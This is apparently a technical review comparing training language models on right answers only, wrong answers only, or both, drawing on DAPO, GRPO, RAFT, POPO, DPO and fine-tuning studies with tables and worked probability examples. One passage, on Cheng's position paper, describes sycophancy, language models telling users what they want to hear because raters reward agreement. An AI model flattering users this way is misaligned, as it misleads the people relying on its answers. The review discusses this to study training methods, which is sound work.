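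A more direct test needs a task on which the model starts near zero. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, ran such a test with Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained each model on mathematics and, separately, on SynLogic, a set of artificial logic puzzles. Their two-sided method was DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong. For the one-sided runs, they kept DAPO's settings but removed either the right or the wrong answers from the update. The table gives accuracy in percent after 300 steps.

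| Model and test | Before training | Both kinds of sample | Positive-only | Negative-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 70.3 | 68.7 |
| Llama, MATH500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 35.7 | 36.9 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 24.8 | 1.5 |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 13.0 | 0.0 |

On mathematics, it made little difference whether Wu and colleagues removed the positive or the negative samples. On the puzzles, neither model learned anything from negative-only training, while positive-only training achieved more than half of the gain from using both. The p/(1 − p) ratio predicts this result. The result also shows that variety isn't enough by itself, because negative-only training kept Qwen's entropy up on the puzzles too, without making the model more accurate.

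Wu and colleagues say that whether penalties help depends on whether the model is already good at the task, and they class Llama on mathematics as a weak case. But their own figures suggest a lower threshold. Llama started at 32.5% on MATH500 and gained 4.4 points from negative-only training, compared with 3.2 from positive-only training and 6.1 from both. A success rate of about a third seems to be enough and one or two percent is too low, but the results don't show where between these the penalties become useful.

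The puzzle result is a less severe test of Zhu and colleagues' method than it may seem, because the negative-only run used different weights. Under DAPO's group-relative weights, wrong answers supply only about 1.5% of the expected update when the success rate is 1.5%, so the run had very little signal from the start. Zhu and colleagues gave every wrong answer a full weight of −1. A run with those weights would probably have failed on the puzzles too, but because of noise.

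Sources disagree about whether negative-only training improves Llama. The published version of the negative-reinforcement paper adds Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a third model, and Zhu and colleagues report consistent improvement from negative-only training in its abstract. But according to a summary of the paper on the website Paper Notes, every method made Llama worse, and negative-only training did the least damage. Wu and colleagues' comparison, which used a different set of problems, found gains on mathematics from all three kinds of training. The evidence for a gain on Llama is therefore mixed, and the gains Wu and colleagues measured are small compared with Qwen's.

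### Different starting models, different failures

Negative-only training can be unstable even when the model's success rate is high. Zhu and colleagues report that accuracy declines noticeably after hundreds of gradient steps. The decline didn't occur with their combined method, Weighted-REINFORCE, which also rewards right answers but at a tenth of the weight. They conclude that negative-only training may not preserve a model's existing knowledge for long, and suggest using it as a warm-up before ordinary training.

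Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the one-sided runs on three models and found more serious problems. They trained each model for 300 steps on DAPO-Math, another set of mathematics problems, with eight answers per prompt, and compared these runs with DAPO.

The mildest result came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model used by Zhu and colleagues. Training on either kind of sample alone raised its training reward, but less than training on both. Tang and colleagues also counted the AIME 2024 and 2025 problems on which its accuracy rose or fell by more than ten percentage points. In both one-sided runs, more problems improved than declined. At Pass@32, negative-only training scored about the same as DAPO, so it did not show the advantage over repeated attempts that Zhu and colleagues had found against GRPO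 and PPO.

On Qwen3-8B-Base, which had been pretrained but not fine-tuned, the two one-sided runs failed in different ways. With negative-only training, the reward rose and fell without lasting improvement, and the model's answers eventually turned into garbled text. With positive-only training, the reward fell sharply and then recovered, but the model's solutions grew shorter until it guessed the final answer without reasoning, and its performance on most of the AIME problems got worse.

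DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was already a capable reasoner, because DeepSeek had fine-tuned it on solutions written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Training it on only positive or only negative samples damaged it, and only the combination produced steady improvement. Its answers grew longer with negative-only training and shorter with positive-only training. The negative-only run did worse than the positive-only run on the training problems but better on the validation problems, which Tang and colleagues take as a sign that penalties help a model generalise.

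The starting success rate can't account for all of this. After GRPO, the distilled model scored 59.4% on AIME 2024, compared with 26.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 32.4% for Qwen3-8B-Base. It almost certainly had the highest success rate before training too, so if that rate mattered most, negative-only training should have worked best on it.

Other differences between the studies may matter as much. Tang and colleagues describe Zhu and colleagues' training problems as simple, and even the same model succeeds less often during training when the problems are harder. Tang and colleagues also split each batch into 16 updates, compared with Zhu and colleagues' four, so by the last update the answers came from a more outdated copy of the model.

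Such a mismatch between the model and its samples is particularly risky for negative-only training, whose rewards are those of positive-only training minus 1. Let μ_v be the probability of answer v under the model that generates the samples, π_v its probability under the model in training, and g(v), as before, the gradient of log π_v. Without a correction for the mismatch, the expected updates are related as follows:

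negative-only update = positive-only update − Σ_v μ_v g(v)

The last term is zero only if the samples match the model on average. Otherwise the term, with its minus sign, is the gradient of the KL divergence of μ from π, which is the average of log(μ/π) over the sampled answers. Following this gradient increases the divergence, so negative-only training pushes the model away from μ, the distribution the answers were sampled from.

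This could produce garbled text. For example, if the model gives a nonsense token a probability of 0.001 but the software that generates the answers gives it only 0.0005, the token turns up and gets penalised half as often as it should. With a step size of η, the extra term raises the token's logit by 0.0005η per sample on average. This effect is tiny, but it can add up over the thousands of tokens in a long answer, and it grows as the token becomes more probable in the trained model.

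Such mismatches occur even when the two copies of the model have the same weights, because the program that generates answers and the one that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities. The ratio in the training loss usually compares two copies within the training program, so it doesn't correct for this. Tang and colleagues measured the gap and found that negative samples widen it, especially when given more weight. They attribute the garbled text to penalties that continually move probability away from likely tokens. That explanation is compatible with the mismatch, but it requires either a mismatch of some kind or a great deal of noise, because with perfectly matched samples the pushes on well-established tokens cancel on average.

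Positive-only training has the opposite problem, the pull toward the sampled distribution that Marek and Ryabinin described. Relative to rewards centred on the success rate p, positive-only training adds p to every reward and negative-only training subtracts 1 − p. Training on both kinds of sample with centred rewards adds no constant, which could explain why only the combination worked on the distilled model. On a strong model, p is high and 1 − p is small, so negative-only training should be the safer of the two. The validation results for the distilled model fit this prediction, but the training results do not.

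Tang and colleagues did not test these explanations against each other, and what a model learned before the experiment may matter separately. A model without fine-tuning, such as Qwen3-8B-Base, has seen every kind of text, so the probability taken from wrong answers may have more bad alternatives to move to. Noisy updates could easily disturb a distilled model's finely tuned way of reasoning. To separate these causes from the success rate, an experiment would have to train one model with identical settings on easy and hard problems of the same kind. Wu and colleagues come closest with Qwen on mathematics and on puzzles, but the subject changes along with the success rate.

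Tang and colleagues also measured how often the models wrote short word sequences that had not appeared earlier in training. Negative-only training produced the most new sequences and positive-only training the fewest, and they conclude that negative samples help a model discover new ways of reasoning. But the measure counts new nonsense as well as new ideas, so garbled text would score very well.

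### Are prohibitions easier to specify than preferences?

Some of the enthusiasm for negative samples rests on the more general argument that people can specify what is wrong with an answer much more completely than what makes one answer better than another. Cheng (2026) makes this argument in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, a position paper without experiments of its own. Preferences depend on who is asking and why, and their parts affect each other. For example, the right amount of detail depends on the reader's expertise and affects what counts as concise. A prohibition such as "do not invent citations" either applies or doesn't, and a reviewer can check it without settling anything else.

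Cheng uses this difference to explain sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. Raters choosing between two answers often favour the one that agrees with the user, so training on their choices rewards agreement. Prohibitions avoid this problem. Cheng also argues that each new prohibition rules out more bad answers without letting earlier ones back in, until nearly all the answers left are acceptable.

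Zhu and colleagues' results, which Cheng cites as support, fit the argument poorly. In mathematics, the same automatic check identifies right and wrong answers, so neither is easier to specify. The check also gives much more information when the answer is right. A model that learns the answer to an AIME problem is 204 can rule out the other 999 possibilities, while one that learns only that the answer isn't 617 still has 999 left.

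The claim about accumulation is true of a list of rules but not of training by gradient steps, because a new penalty can move probability back to a wrong answer that was already penalised. A penalty also applies to one particular answer, and training has to generalise from it to the rest, whereas a rule against inventing citations covers all of them.

Prohibitions are more useful when most of a model's answers are already acceptable. If an assistant answers most requests harmlessly and training penalises a harmful reply, most of the probability that reply loses can go to harmless ones. Cheng recommends prohibitions mainly for safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency, and accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive examples.

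An earlier method for reducing harmful answers shows how difficult it is to do without positive samples even there. Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, wanted to use only answers that people had labelled as harmful, partly because they found toxic content among the supposedly preferred answers in existing datasets. They warn that simply lowering the probability of the harmful answers causes "catastrophic unlearning", which makes the model useless. Their method, Distributional Dispreference Optimization (D2O), therefore contrasts each harmful answer y_l with K answers y₁ to y_K that the model has written itself:

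L = −log sigmoid( (β/K) Σ_i log[π(y_i | x) / π_ref(y_i | x)] − α log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Here α and β are positive constants, and the loss is close to the DPO loss, except that an average over the model's own answers replaces the preferred answer. Duan and colleagues used 11 such answers per prompt, and gave the model moral instructions while it wrote them so that fewer would be harmful. Cheng counts D2O among the methods that learn from dispreferred samples only. People do label only negative samples, but the updates also raise the probability of other answers.

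Duan and colleagues also tested simpler methods on Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, using about 14,000 prompts. The original model scored 1.36 on their harmfulness scale, where lower is less harmful. Training that only lowered the probability of the harmful answers reduced the score to 1.21, while fine-tuning on only the preferred answers reduced it to −0.35. The fine-tuning also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 38.6 to 33.2. Plain penalties did poorly here, in a setting that should suit them, but the answers came from a fixed dataset, so this comparison is weak evidence about on-policy penalties.

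### Which wrong answers are most useful

Zhu and colleagues gave every wrong answer the same weight, but near-misses may deserve more. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* trains a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate them, giving it a high reward when its final answer is wrong but its format is correct and its reasoning looks sound. A separate reward model and a language-model judge assess the reasoning. Correct answers earn much less. Badly formatted ones earn a penalty, because otherwise the generator's answer could count as wrong just because the checker couldn't read it. In one example, the reward model scored the generator's wrong solution 3.34, the correct solution 3.21, and an ordinary wrong answer to the same problem −3.13.

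The experiment then ran DPO on three target models that had already been trained with GRPO, using these solutions as the dispreferred answers and each model's own right answers as the preferred ones. The models took four tests of competition mathematics, one of general mathematics and two of science. Training on the manufactured near-misses raised every model's average score above that of GRPO alone, by about two points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. None of the other ways of using negative samples did so consistently, including DPO with the target model's ordinary wrong answers. That version of DPO used the same kind of preferred answer, so the gain probably came from the choice of wrong answers.

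Each of those pairs also contained a right answer, so the result doesn't show that near-misses alone would be enough. Including the right answer may even be necessary, because penalising a near-miss also penalises the steps it shares with a correct solution. *ResRL* (2026) identifies this overlap as a problem for both GRPO and negative-only training, and observes that weighting negative samples more heavily may do little for Pass@1 even when it improves Pass@k. In a DPO pair, the reward for the right answer offsets much of the penalty on the shared steps, so the net update is strongest where the two solutions differ.

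The choice of wrong answers also matters when training reuses old ones. In *Turning Failures into Value*, Guo, Xiong and colleagues stored a model's failed attempts and trained on them again later. They found that selecting attempts at random was ineffective, and they attribute this to how much the failures differ from one another. Penalties on unrelated mistakes do little to reinforce one another, so a large store of failures is useful only if the training program can select the informative ones.

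## The case for rewarding right answers only, and the risk of overshooting

Training on right answers alone moves probability directly to them, so it avoids the problem of where the probability taken from a penalised answer goes. Rewards also have a better effect on mistakes that never appear in the batch. For two wrong answers v and w, rewarding a right answer changes log(π_v/π_w) by −η(π_v − π_w), so the likelier mistake becomes less probable relative to the other. Penalising a third wrong answer increases the likelier mistake's relative probability instead.

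With a fixed dataset, positive-only training also has a natural stopping point, which penalties lack. The loss on a right answer y is −log π_y, which cannot fall below zero. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* identifies the total loss as the cross-entropy between the right answers in the data and the model, which is lowest when the two distributions match. If one right answer makes up 80% of the dataset and another makes up 20%, training settles at probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, where the updates from the two answers cancel.

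The same paper lists the drawbacks of this stability. The model produces few right answers to hard problems, so much of the computation used to generate answers is wasted. The loss also keeps the model close to the distribution that produced the data, which limits how much it can improve before it needs new samples.

### RAFT and GRPO compared

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, tested how much a model loses when it trains only on its right answers. They revived RAFT, or reward-ranked fine-tuning. The model writes several answers to each problem, a checker discards the wrong ones, and the model trains on the rest before writing new answers. Each round used 1,024 mathematics problems, with four answers per problem. A variant, RAFT++, adds the probability ratio and clipping that GRPO uses.

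The comparison included a version of REINFORCE with rewards of +1 and −1 and no baseline. Xiong and colleagues tuned each method's settings separately. The table shows single-attempt accuracy in percent, averaged over three mathematics tests.

| Method | Answers used | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | Right | 52.3 | 25.9 |
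| RAFT++ | Right | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | Both | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| Repeated DPO on new samples | Both | 48.8 | not reported |
| PPO | Both | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | Both | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | Both, from mixed groups only | 56.4 | 28.5 |

RAFT++ scored within a point of GRPO on both models. It beat REINFORCE by 2.2 points on Qwen and 3.4 on Llama, although REINFORCE used the same clipping and had more samples. Training on wrong answers at full weight therefore made the models worse, while GRPO's weighting of them brought a small gain. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the final answer may be too coarse a basis for penalising a whole solution.

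RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed sharply around iteration 100 and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to RAFT++'s much faster fall in entropy, because a model that keeps writing similar solutions finds few new ones to reward. To test this, they raised the upper clipping limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 for Llama, which lets rare tokens in right answers gain more probability before clipping stops them. Entropy became steadier and RAFT++ did better late in training, so positive-only training can postpone the plateau.

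In a separate set of runs, Xiong and colleagues removed parts of the REINFORCE batches for Llama. Dropping the problems on which all four answers were wrong improved the training reward the most, while dropping those on which all four were right did little. Their Reinforce-Rej method drops both kinds of problem. With rewards of +1 and −1, every answer in an all-wrong group has a weight of −1, so the update only penalises answers, on a problem where the success rate is probably low and penalties are mostly noise. Xiong and colleagues also blame high variance and misleading gradients for the harm these groups do.

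They conclude that GRPO's main advantage over REINFORCE is that it ignores these groups. But subtracting each group's average reward also gives all-wrong groups zero weight, and in their run making only this change, the reward did not improve and the model moved further from its starting point. The runs show that full penalties on all-wrong groups do harm, but something else must contribute to GRPO's advantage.

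The study measured only single-attempt accuracy, so it could not detect the losses at large k that Zhu and colleagues found with positive-only training.

### Positive-only training with an anchor

Xu and Fang (2026), in *Improving Reasoning Ability via Asynchronous On-Policy Self-Distillation under Positive Rollouts*, went further and designed a positive-only method to outperform GRPO. Their argument is that the space of wrong answers is so large that penalising a few of them covers very little of it. Positive-Only Policy Optimization (POPO) samples eight answers per problem, keeps the right ones, and weights each by its share of their total probability:

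w_i = π(y_i) / Σ_j π(y_j)

The weights add up to one, so a reward step lowers the logit of any wrong answer v by ηπ_v in total. Xu and Fang call this an implicit negative gradient. It is the ordinary softmax rule, and it applies equally to RAFT and supervised fine-tuning. It explains why training can reduce wrong answers without penalising them, but not why POPO should beat other positive-only methods. The rule also lowers the logit of any right answer that the model didn't sample.

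POPO adds a bonus for entropy, with a coefficient β of 0.01. The bonus changes the reduction in the wrong answer's logit to

ηπ_v [1 + β(log π_v + H)]

where H is the entropy over whole answers. It lowers likely answers a little more and unlikely ones a little less. With three possible answers and an entropy of 0.94, the reduction for a wrong answer with a probability of 0.5 grows by only a quarter of one percent.

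The anchor, which replaces the usual KL penalty, is a second copy of the model whose parameters move a thousandth of the way toward the trained model's after each step. A term in the loss keeps the two copies' internal representations of right answers similar. Xu and Fang prove that the two copies' parameters stay close together, but this doesn't limit how far the model can eventually move, because the anchor moves with it. The anchor mainly prevents sudden changes, since the starting model still makes up half of the anchor's weighted average after about 700 steps.

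The table gives average Pass@8 on five mathematics tests. The R1-Distill models are DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models.

| Starting model | Before | GRPO | Best GRPO variant | POPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 44.0 | 50.2 | 51.2 | 53.1 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 51.1 | 57.0 | 58.4 | 59.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.5 | 61.2 | 62.2 | 63.1 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 60.0 | 65.6 | 66.2 | 66.2 |

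POPO also beat GRPO by 3.1 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 2.3 on DeepSeekMath-7B. But most of its advantage on the Qwen models came from AIME. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, POPO scored 36.7% on AIME 2025 and GRPO scored 30.0%, a difference of two problems out of 30, and the two methods tied on MATH500. On R1-Distill-7B, POPO trailed GRPO on three of the five tests.

The added parts seem to matter as much as the choice of samples. Xu and Fang removed them one at a time on the 1.5B Qwen model and averaged the scores on AIME 2025 and OlympiadBench. The full method scored 37.3. Removing the slow anchor update reduced this to 30.9, removing the similarity term to 31.7, and weighting all right answers equally to 32.9. GRPO averaged 33.3 on the same tests, so POPO beat it only with all its parts in place.

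The weights may also encourage the model to repeat itself. If two right answers are each 400 tokens long, one with a typical token probability of 0.82 and the other 0.80, the first is about 20,000 times as probable as the second, so the formula gives it nearly all the weight. This did no visible harm at Pass@8, but eight attempts are too few to reveal the loss of rarer solutions.

### Two kinds of overshooting

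Zhou and colleagues object that positive-only training overshoots. Their objection covers both a sudden jump in the probability of an improbable answer and a gradual concentration of probability on a likely one. To see both effects, suppose a prompt has two right answers, a and b, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and a wrong answer with a probability of 0.5. The table shows the effect of a single reward with η = 1.

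| | Start | After rewarding a | After rewarding b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (right) | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| b (right) | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Wrong answer | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Success rate | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Entropy | 0.94 | 0.84 | 1.09 |

One reward triples the probability of b, because the increase in a sampled answer's logit, η(1 − π), is largest when the answer is improbable. This is useful if b is a good method that the model rarely tries. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* keeps full-sized steps on improbable right answers because the model would otherwise take a long time to learn them. Raising b's probability this much is a mistake if b reached the right number by luck or contains odd wording, because training reinforces those features too.

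Rewarding a lowers b by a fifth, even though b is right. If the model generates its own training answers, it also samples a four times as often as b. On average, each sample raises the logit of a by 0.20η and that of b by 0.05η, and lowers the wrong answer's by 0.25η. Answer b gains at first, but a gains faster, and their log-ratio changes by

change in log(π_a / π_b) = η(1 − p)(π_a − π_b)

If we follow this average update in very small steps until the success rate reaches 95%, a ends at about 0.885 and b at about 0.065. The ratio between them grows from 4:1 to nearly 14:1. If they had kept their original ratio, they would have ended at 0.76 and 0.19.

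Training on a fixed dataset with the two right answers in a ratio of 4 to 1 would eventually return the model to that ratio. On-policy training has no such correction, because each new batch comes from the changed model and contains even more of answer a. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this as a feedback loop that ends in collapse, since a narrower model also produces fewer new successes to reinforce.

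The average drift also occurs when wrong answers are penalised through a constant baseline, because the baseline leaves the average on-policy update unchanged. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, derive the same kind of drift for GRPO. When they trained a small softmax model with three right answers, GRPO concentrated on the one that was most likely at the start. When the right answers started out equally likely, which one came to dominate was random. Rare answers are especially vulnerable because they are often missing from the samples. Even at its starting probability of 0.1, b is absent from 43% of groups of eight, and rewards in those groups can't raise its probability directly.

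Positive-only training also concentrates probability on fewer solutions, because methods such as RAFT keep updating the model on problems it always solves. A solution that becomes rare enough by chance may never appear again.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, conclude that STaR, another method that trains on the model's own right answers, eventually concentrates probability on one of them, while GRPO preserves the ratio between right answers on average and loses variety only through noise. They reach a different result for GRPO because they assume training multiplies the probability of every equally rewarded answer by the same factor, whereas the ordinary softmax gradient gives likelier answers a larger factor. Neither model accounts for the parameters that answers share in a real network.

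### How much variety models lose

Experiments confirm the concentration but don't show that positive samples cause all of it. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and then removed either the negative or the positive weights. The table gives average scores in percent on five mathematics tests, and the last column gives Pass@64 on a coding test and an instruction-following test.

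| Training | Entropy | Mathematics, one attempt | Mathematics, Pass@64 | Other tests, Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | 20.4 | 68.4 | 55.3 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 | 53.2 |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 | 52.5 |
| Positive weights only | 0.015 | 42.3 | 67.7 | 52.5 |
| Negative weights only | 0.884 | 42.7 | 73.5 | 44.3 |

Training on positive weights alone gave the lowest entropy and left Pass@64 in mathematics slightly below that of the untrained model. But entropy was almost as low under GRPO with four updates per batch, and going from one update to four lowered entropy far more than removing the negative weights did. The negative-only model had high entropy but did by far the worst on code and instructions, so high entropy did not preserve other abilities.

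Entropy also falls outside mathematics. *EAPO* (2026) reports a rapid decline with positive-only training on open-ended questions. *UloRL* (2025) traces the fall to tokens in right answers that the model already gives a probability above 0.99. Excluding these tokens from training raised entropy in all three models tested. This agrees with the example above, where rewarding the likely answer lowers entropy and rewarding the improbable one raises it. Each training step changes the probability of such a token only slightly, but a solution contains a great many such tokens.

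Some reported collapses may simply have come from problems with numerical precision. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a DAPO run in which entropy collapsed until the experimenters fixed the precision, after which it rose.

### Answers from people and other models

The sudden kind of overshooting is much more likely when the right answers come from outside the model. An on-policy model is rewarded for b only when it writes b, which happens one time in ten, so the average push on b's logit from those rewards is 0.09η per sample. A dataset that contains b gives it the full 0.9η every time. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form of this result, which is that supervised fine-tuning is equivalent to on-policy training with a reward of 1/π for the expert's answer, so an answer with a probability of 0.001 has an effective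 reward of 1,000.

The proposed remedy, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability. After training on 100,000 worked mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy over five tests rose from 21.3% to 23.6% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 37.2% with DFT. On AIME 2024, ordinary fine-tuning reduced its accuracy from 6.7% to 2.5%, while DFT raised it to 8.6%. Both methods used the same expert solutions, so the difference must come from the step sizes.

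DFT gains this stability partly by giving up the stopping point of ordinary fine-tuning, where the model's probabilities match the proportions in the data. If a dataset contains two right answers in a ratio of 4 to 1, multiplying the loss by the current probability makes training maximise an expected reward, with a reward of 0.8 for the more common answer and 0.2 for the other. That expected reward is highest when all the probability is on the more common answer, so DFT takes smaller steps but concentrates probability more than ordinary fine-tuning does.

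Improbable tokens may also be the ones worth learning. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *InfoSFT*, agree that fitting them can cause overfitting and damage earlier abilities, but object that DFT suppresses new behaviour along with the noise. They derive a weight for a token of probability q,

weight = q [logit(0.93) − logit(q)], or 0 if this is negative

where logit(q) here means log(q/(1 − q)), and 0.93 is roughly the average probability the model gives to tokens in its own answers. The table shows how far each method pushes the token's score with η = 1.

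| Token's probability | Ordinary fine-tuning | DFT | InfoSFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

InfoSFT gives the most weight to tokens to which the model assigns moderate probability. Sabbaghi and colleagues report better mathematics scores than DFT on two Qwen models and one Llama model. They also show that their weighting is approximately DFT plus an entropy term, which counteracts the concentration of probability.

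On-policy training reduces the problem of improbable tokens but doesn't remove it. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) finds that these tokens still produce the largest gradients and can dominate an update. Large gradients aren't always harmful, though. *GMTS* (2026) selects tokens by gradient size and reports better reasoning as a result.

### Ways to limit overshooting

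Smaller steps prevent the sudden jumps. With η = 0.1, one reward takes b from 0.10 to about 0.11 instead of 0.30. Smaller steps don't prevent gradual concentration, since the drift to 0.885 and 0.065 was calculated for very small steps.

A KL penalty does pull the probabilities of the right answers back towards their original ratio. The distribution that maximises reward minus β times the KL is proportional to π_ref × exp(R/β), which multiplies the probability of every right answer by the same factor. With β = 0.25, the example would settle at 0.79 for a, 0.20 for b and 0.02 for the wrong answer. A stronger penalty lowers accuracy, and with β = 1 the wrong answer keeps a probability of 0.27.

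This protection works only for right answers that the model samples. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, prove that right answers with a higher initial probability are more likely to benefit from training, because the model is more likely to sample them. If the model never samples b, training treats b as unrewarded, and its probability falls to 0.004 when β = 0.25.

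Entropy bonuses have mixed results because they also spread probability over wrong answers. Gai and colleagues found that a bonus helped on Countdown puzzles but hurt on MATH500, where an entropy penalty worked better. They attribute the difference to Countdown having more distinct right solutions. Jin and colleagues used a bonus that applies only when entropy falls below its starting level. It raised GRPO's Pass@64 in mathematics from 71.3% to 73.8%, and its single-attempt accuracy from 45.0% to 45.4%.

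Stopping training early preserves variety but leaves accuracy lower. In the example, stopping at a success rate of 80% would leave b at its original probability of 0.10, but the wrong answer would still have a probability of 0.20. Gai and colleagues also warn that stopping early can improve Pass@k but reduce Pass@1.

A more targeted approach is to reward rare right answers more than common ones. Gai and colleagues subtract γ log π_ref from the reward of right answers only, where γ is a positive constant. Combined with the KL penalty, this changes the final ratio of a's probability to b's from 4 to 4^(1 − γ/β), so the two become equally likely when γ = β. Lochab and colleagues instead penalise the model for spreading probability unevenly among right answers, and report gains of up to ten points in Pass@64 on AIME 2024 with similar single-attempt accuracy. Both teams added their changes to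 GRPO, which also penalises wrong answers, so their results don't show whether these changes would be enough for purely positive training.

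## Preference pairs: what training on a right and a wrong answer together adds

Zhou and colleagues recommend training on right and wrong answers together. Preference training is the simplest form of this, because every update uses one of each.

### The DPO gradient

Write m for the quantity inside the sigmoid of the DPO loss, which is β times the difference between the log-ratios of the preferred answer y_w and the dispreferred answer y_l. It grows from zero as training separates the two. The loss is −log sigmoid(m), and its slope with respect to m is −sigmoid(−m). The reference model is frozen, so only the two log π terms depend on the parameters. The chain rule then gives the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derive:

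gradient of L = −β sigmoid(−m) × [gradient of log π(y_w | x) − gradient of log π(y_l | x)]

A training step moves against this gradient, rewarding y_w and penalising y_l with the same weight, W = β sigmoid(−m). This weight shrinks as the pair becomes better separated.

The weight starts at β/2. With β = 0.1, it halves once the odds of y_w against y_l have grown about 59,000-fold. That is a modest change for answers of 200 tokens, since it takes a shift of less than 6% per token. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without the weight can make the model degenerate, which fits the earlier claim that penalties on a fixed dataset have no natural stopping point.

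### One pair in a plain softmax

In a softmax over whole answers, a reward and a penalty of the same weight have opposite effects on the logit of any answer outside the pair. These effects cancel, which leaves a simple update:

- the logit of y_w rises by ηW;
- the logit of y_l falls by ηW;
- no other logit changes.

On the earlier prompt, the right answer has a probability of 0.01 and three wrong answers have 0.55, 0.40 and 0.04. The table shows the update from pairing the right answer with the wrong answer at 0.55, split into its two halves. All entries are for a small step and are multiples of ηW.

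| Step | Change in log-probability of the right answer | Its log-odds against 0.55 | Against 0.40 | Against 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward the right answer | +1.44 | +1.54 | +1.39 | +1.03 |
| Penalise the 0.55 answer | +0.10 | +0.46 | −0.39 | −0.03 |
| Both, as a pair | +1.54 | +2.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 |

The main fault of penalising the wrong answer alone is that it makes the right answer less probable relative to the answer with probability 0.40. Training on the pair fixes this, mostly through the reward for the right answer, which supplies 94% of the rise in that answer's log-probability. The right answer would gain even more relative to the 0.40 answer if the reward were used without the penalty. The penalty helps by further separating the right answer from the one wrong answer in the pair.

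About 85% of the probability taken from the 0.55 answer still goes to the 0.40 answer, which is also wrong. The right answer gets 6%, compared with 0.5% under the penalty alone. The 0.40 answer gains even though it appears in no pair, because the softmax rescales all the probabilities.

### The 2024 experiments

The best-known evidence for using negative samples in preference training is *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024). Tajwar, Singh and colleagues varied how probable good answers were under the reference model to study when it helps to make some answers less probable and when it helps to sample new answers during training.

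Their simplest task was a bandit problem, in which a tiny network wrote ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100 and received the average of the tokens' rewards. The reference model was most likely to write tokens near number 15. One reward function peaked at token 20, close to what the model already wrote, and another peaked at token 70, which it rarely wrote.

Tajwar and colleagues compared four methods on a fixed set of samples. Two were positive-only. Best-of-N trains on the best of ten samples, and reward-weighted regression (RWR) gives every sample a positive weight that grows with its reward. The two methods that also used penalties were best-of-N with an added penalty on the other nine samples, and IPO, a relative of DPO with a squared-error loss. The methods with penalties found better policies, but their advantage was smaller when the reward peaked near tokens the model usually produced.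 The penalty added to best-of-N was unstable, so they applied it only to answers whose probability was still above a threshold.

Three further tasks used a language model and rewards based on the length of its answers:

- In Min Length, the shorter answer of each pair was the preferred one, so the ideal answer was far from the model's habits.
- In Mode Length, the preferred answer was the one closer to the average length of 203, which the model already favoured.
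- Skew Length also rewarded short answers, but 95% of the answers in the dataset were cut short, so the data overlapped little with what the model wrote.

DPO clearly beat supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers in Min Length and Skew Length, and the two were about equal in Mode Length.

The last tests used more realistic preferences. For AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for instruction-following, the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model generated both answers to each prompt, and a reward model was used in place of human raters to pick the preferred one. For UltraFeedback, a larger collection, the answers came from stronger models such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and were used to train Mistral-7B. In both cases, DPO improved the reward more than fine-tuning on the preferred answers did.

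### Why rare good answers favoured pairs

Penalties therefore helped most when good answers were improbable. This finding is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' claim, though it looks like the opposite, because the p/(1 − p) argument is about training on negative samples alone. Tajwar and colleagues paired every negative sample with a positive one, which directed probability towards a good answer, and compared these pairs with positive samples alone.

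One reason the penalty helped so much, even though it adds little in the worked example, is that supervised fine-tuning can only reproduce the preferred answers it sees. If answer lengths are spread evenly between 0 and 400, the shorter of two random answers has an average length of 133, so a model trained only on the preferred answers in a fixed dataset will also average 133. Training on the comparison also teaches the model that shorter is better, so it can learn to give answers shorter than that average.

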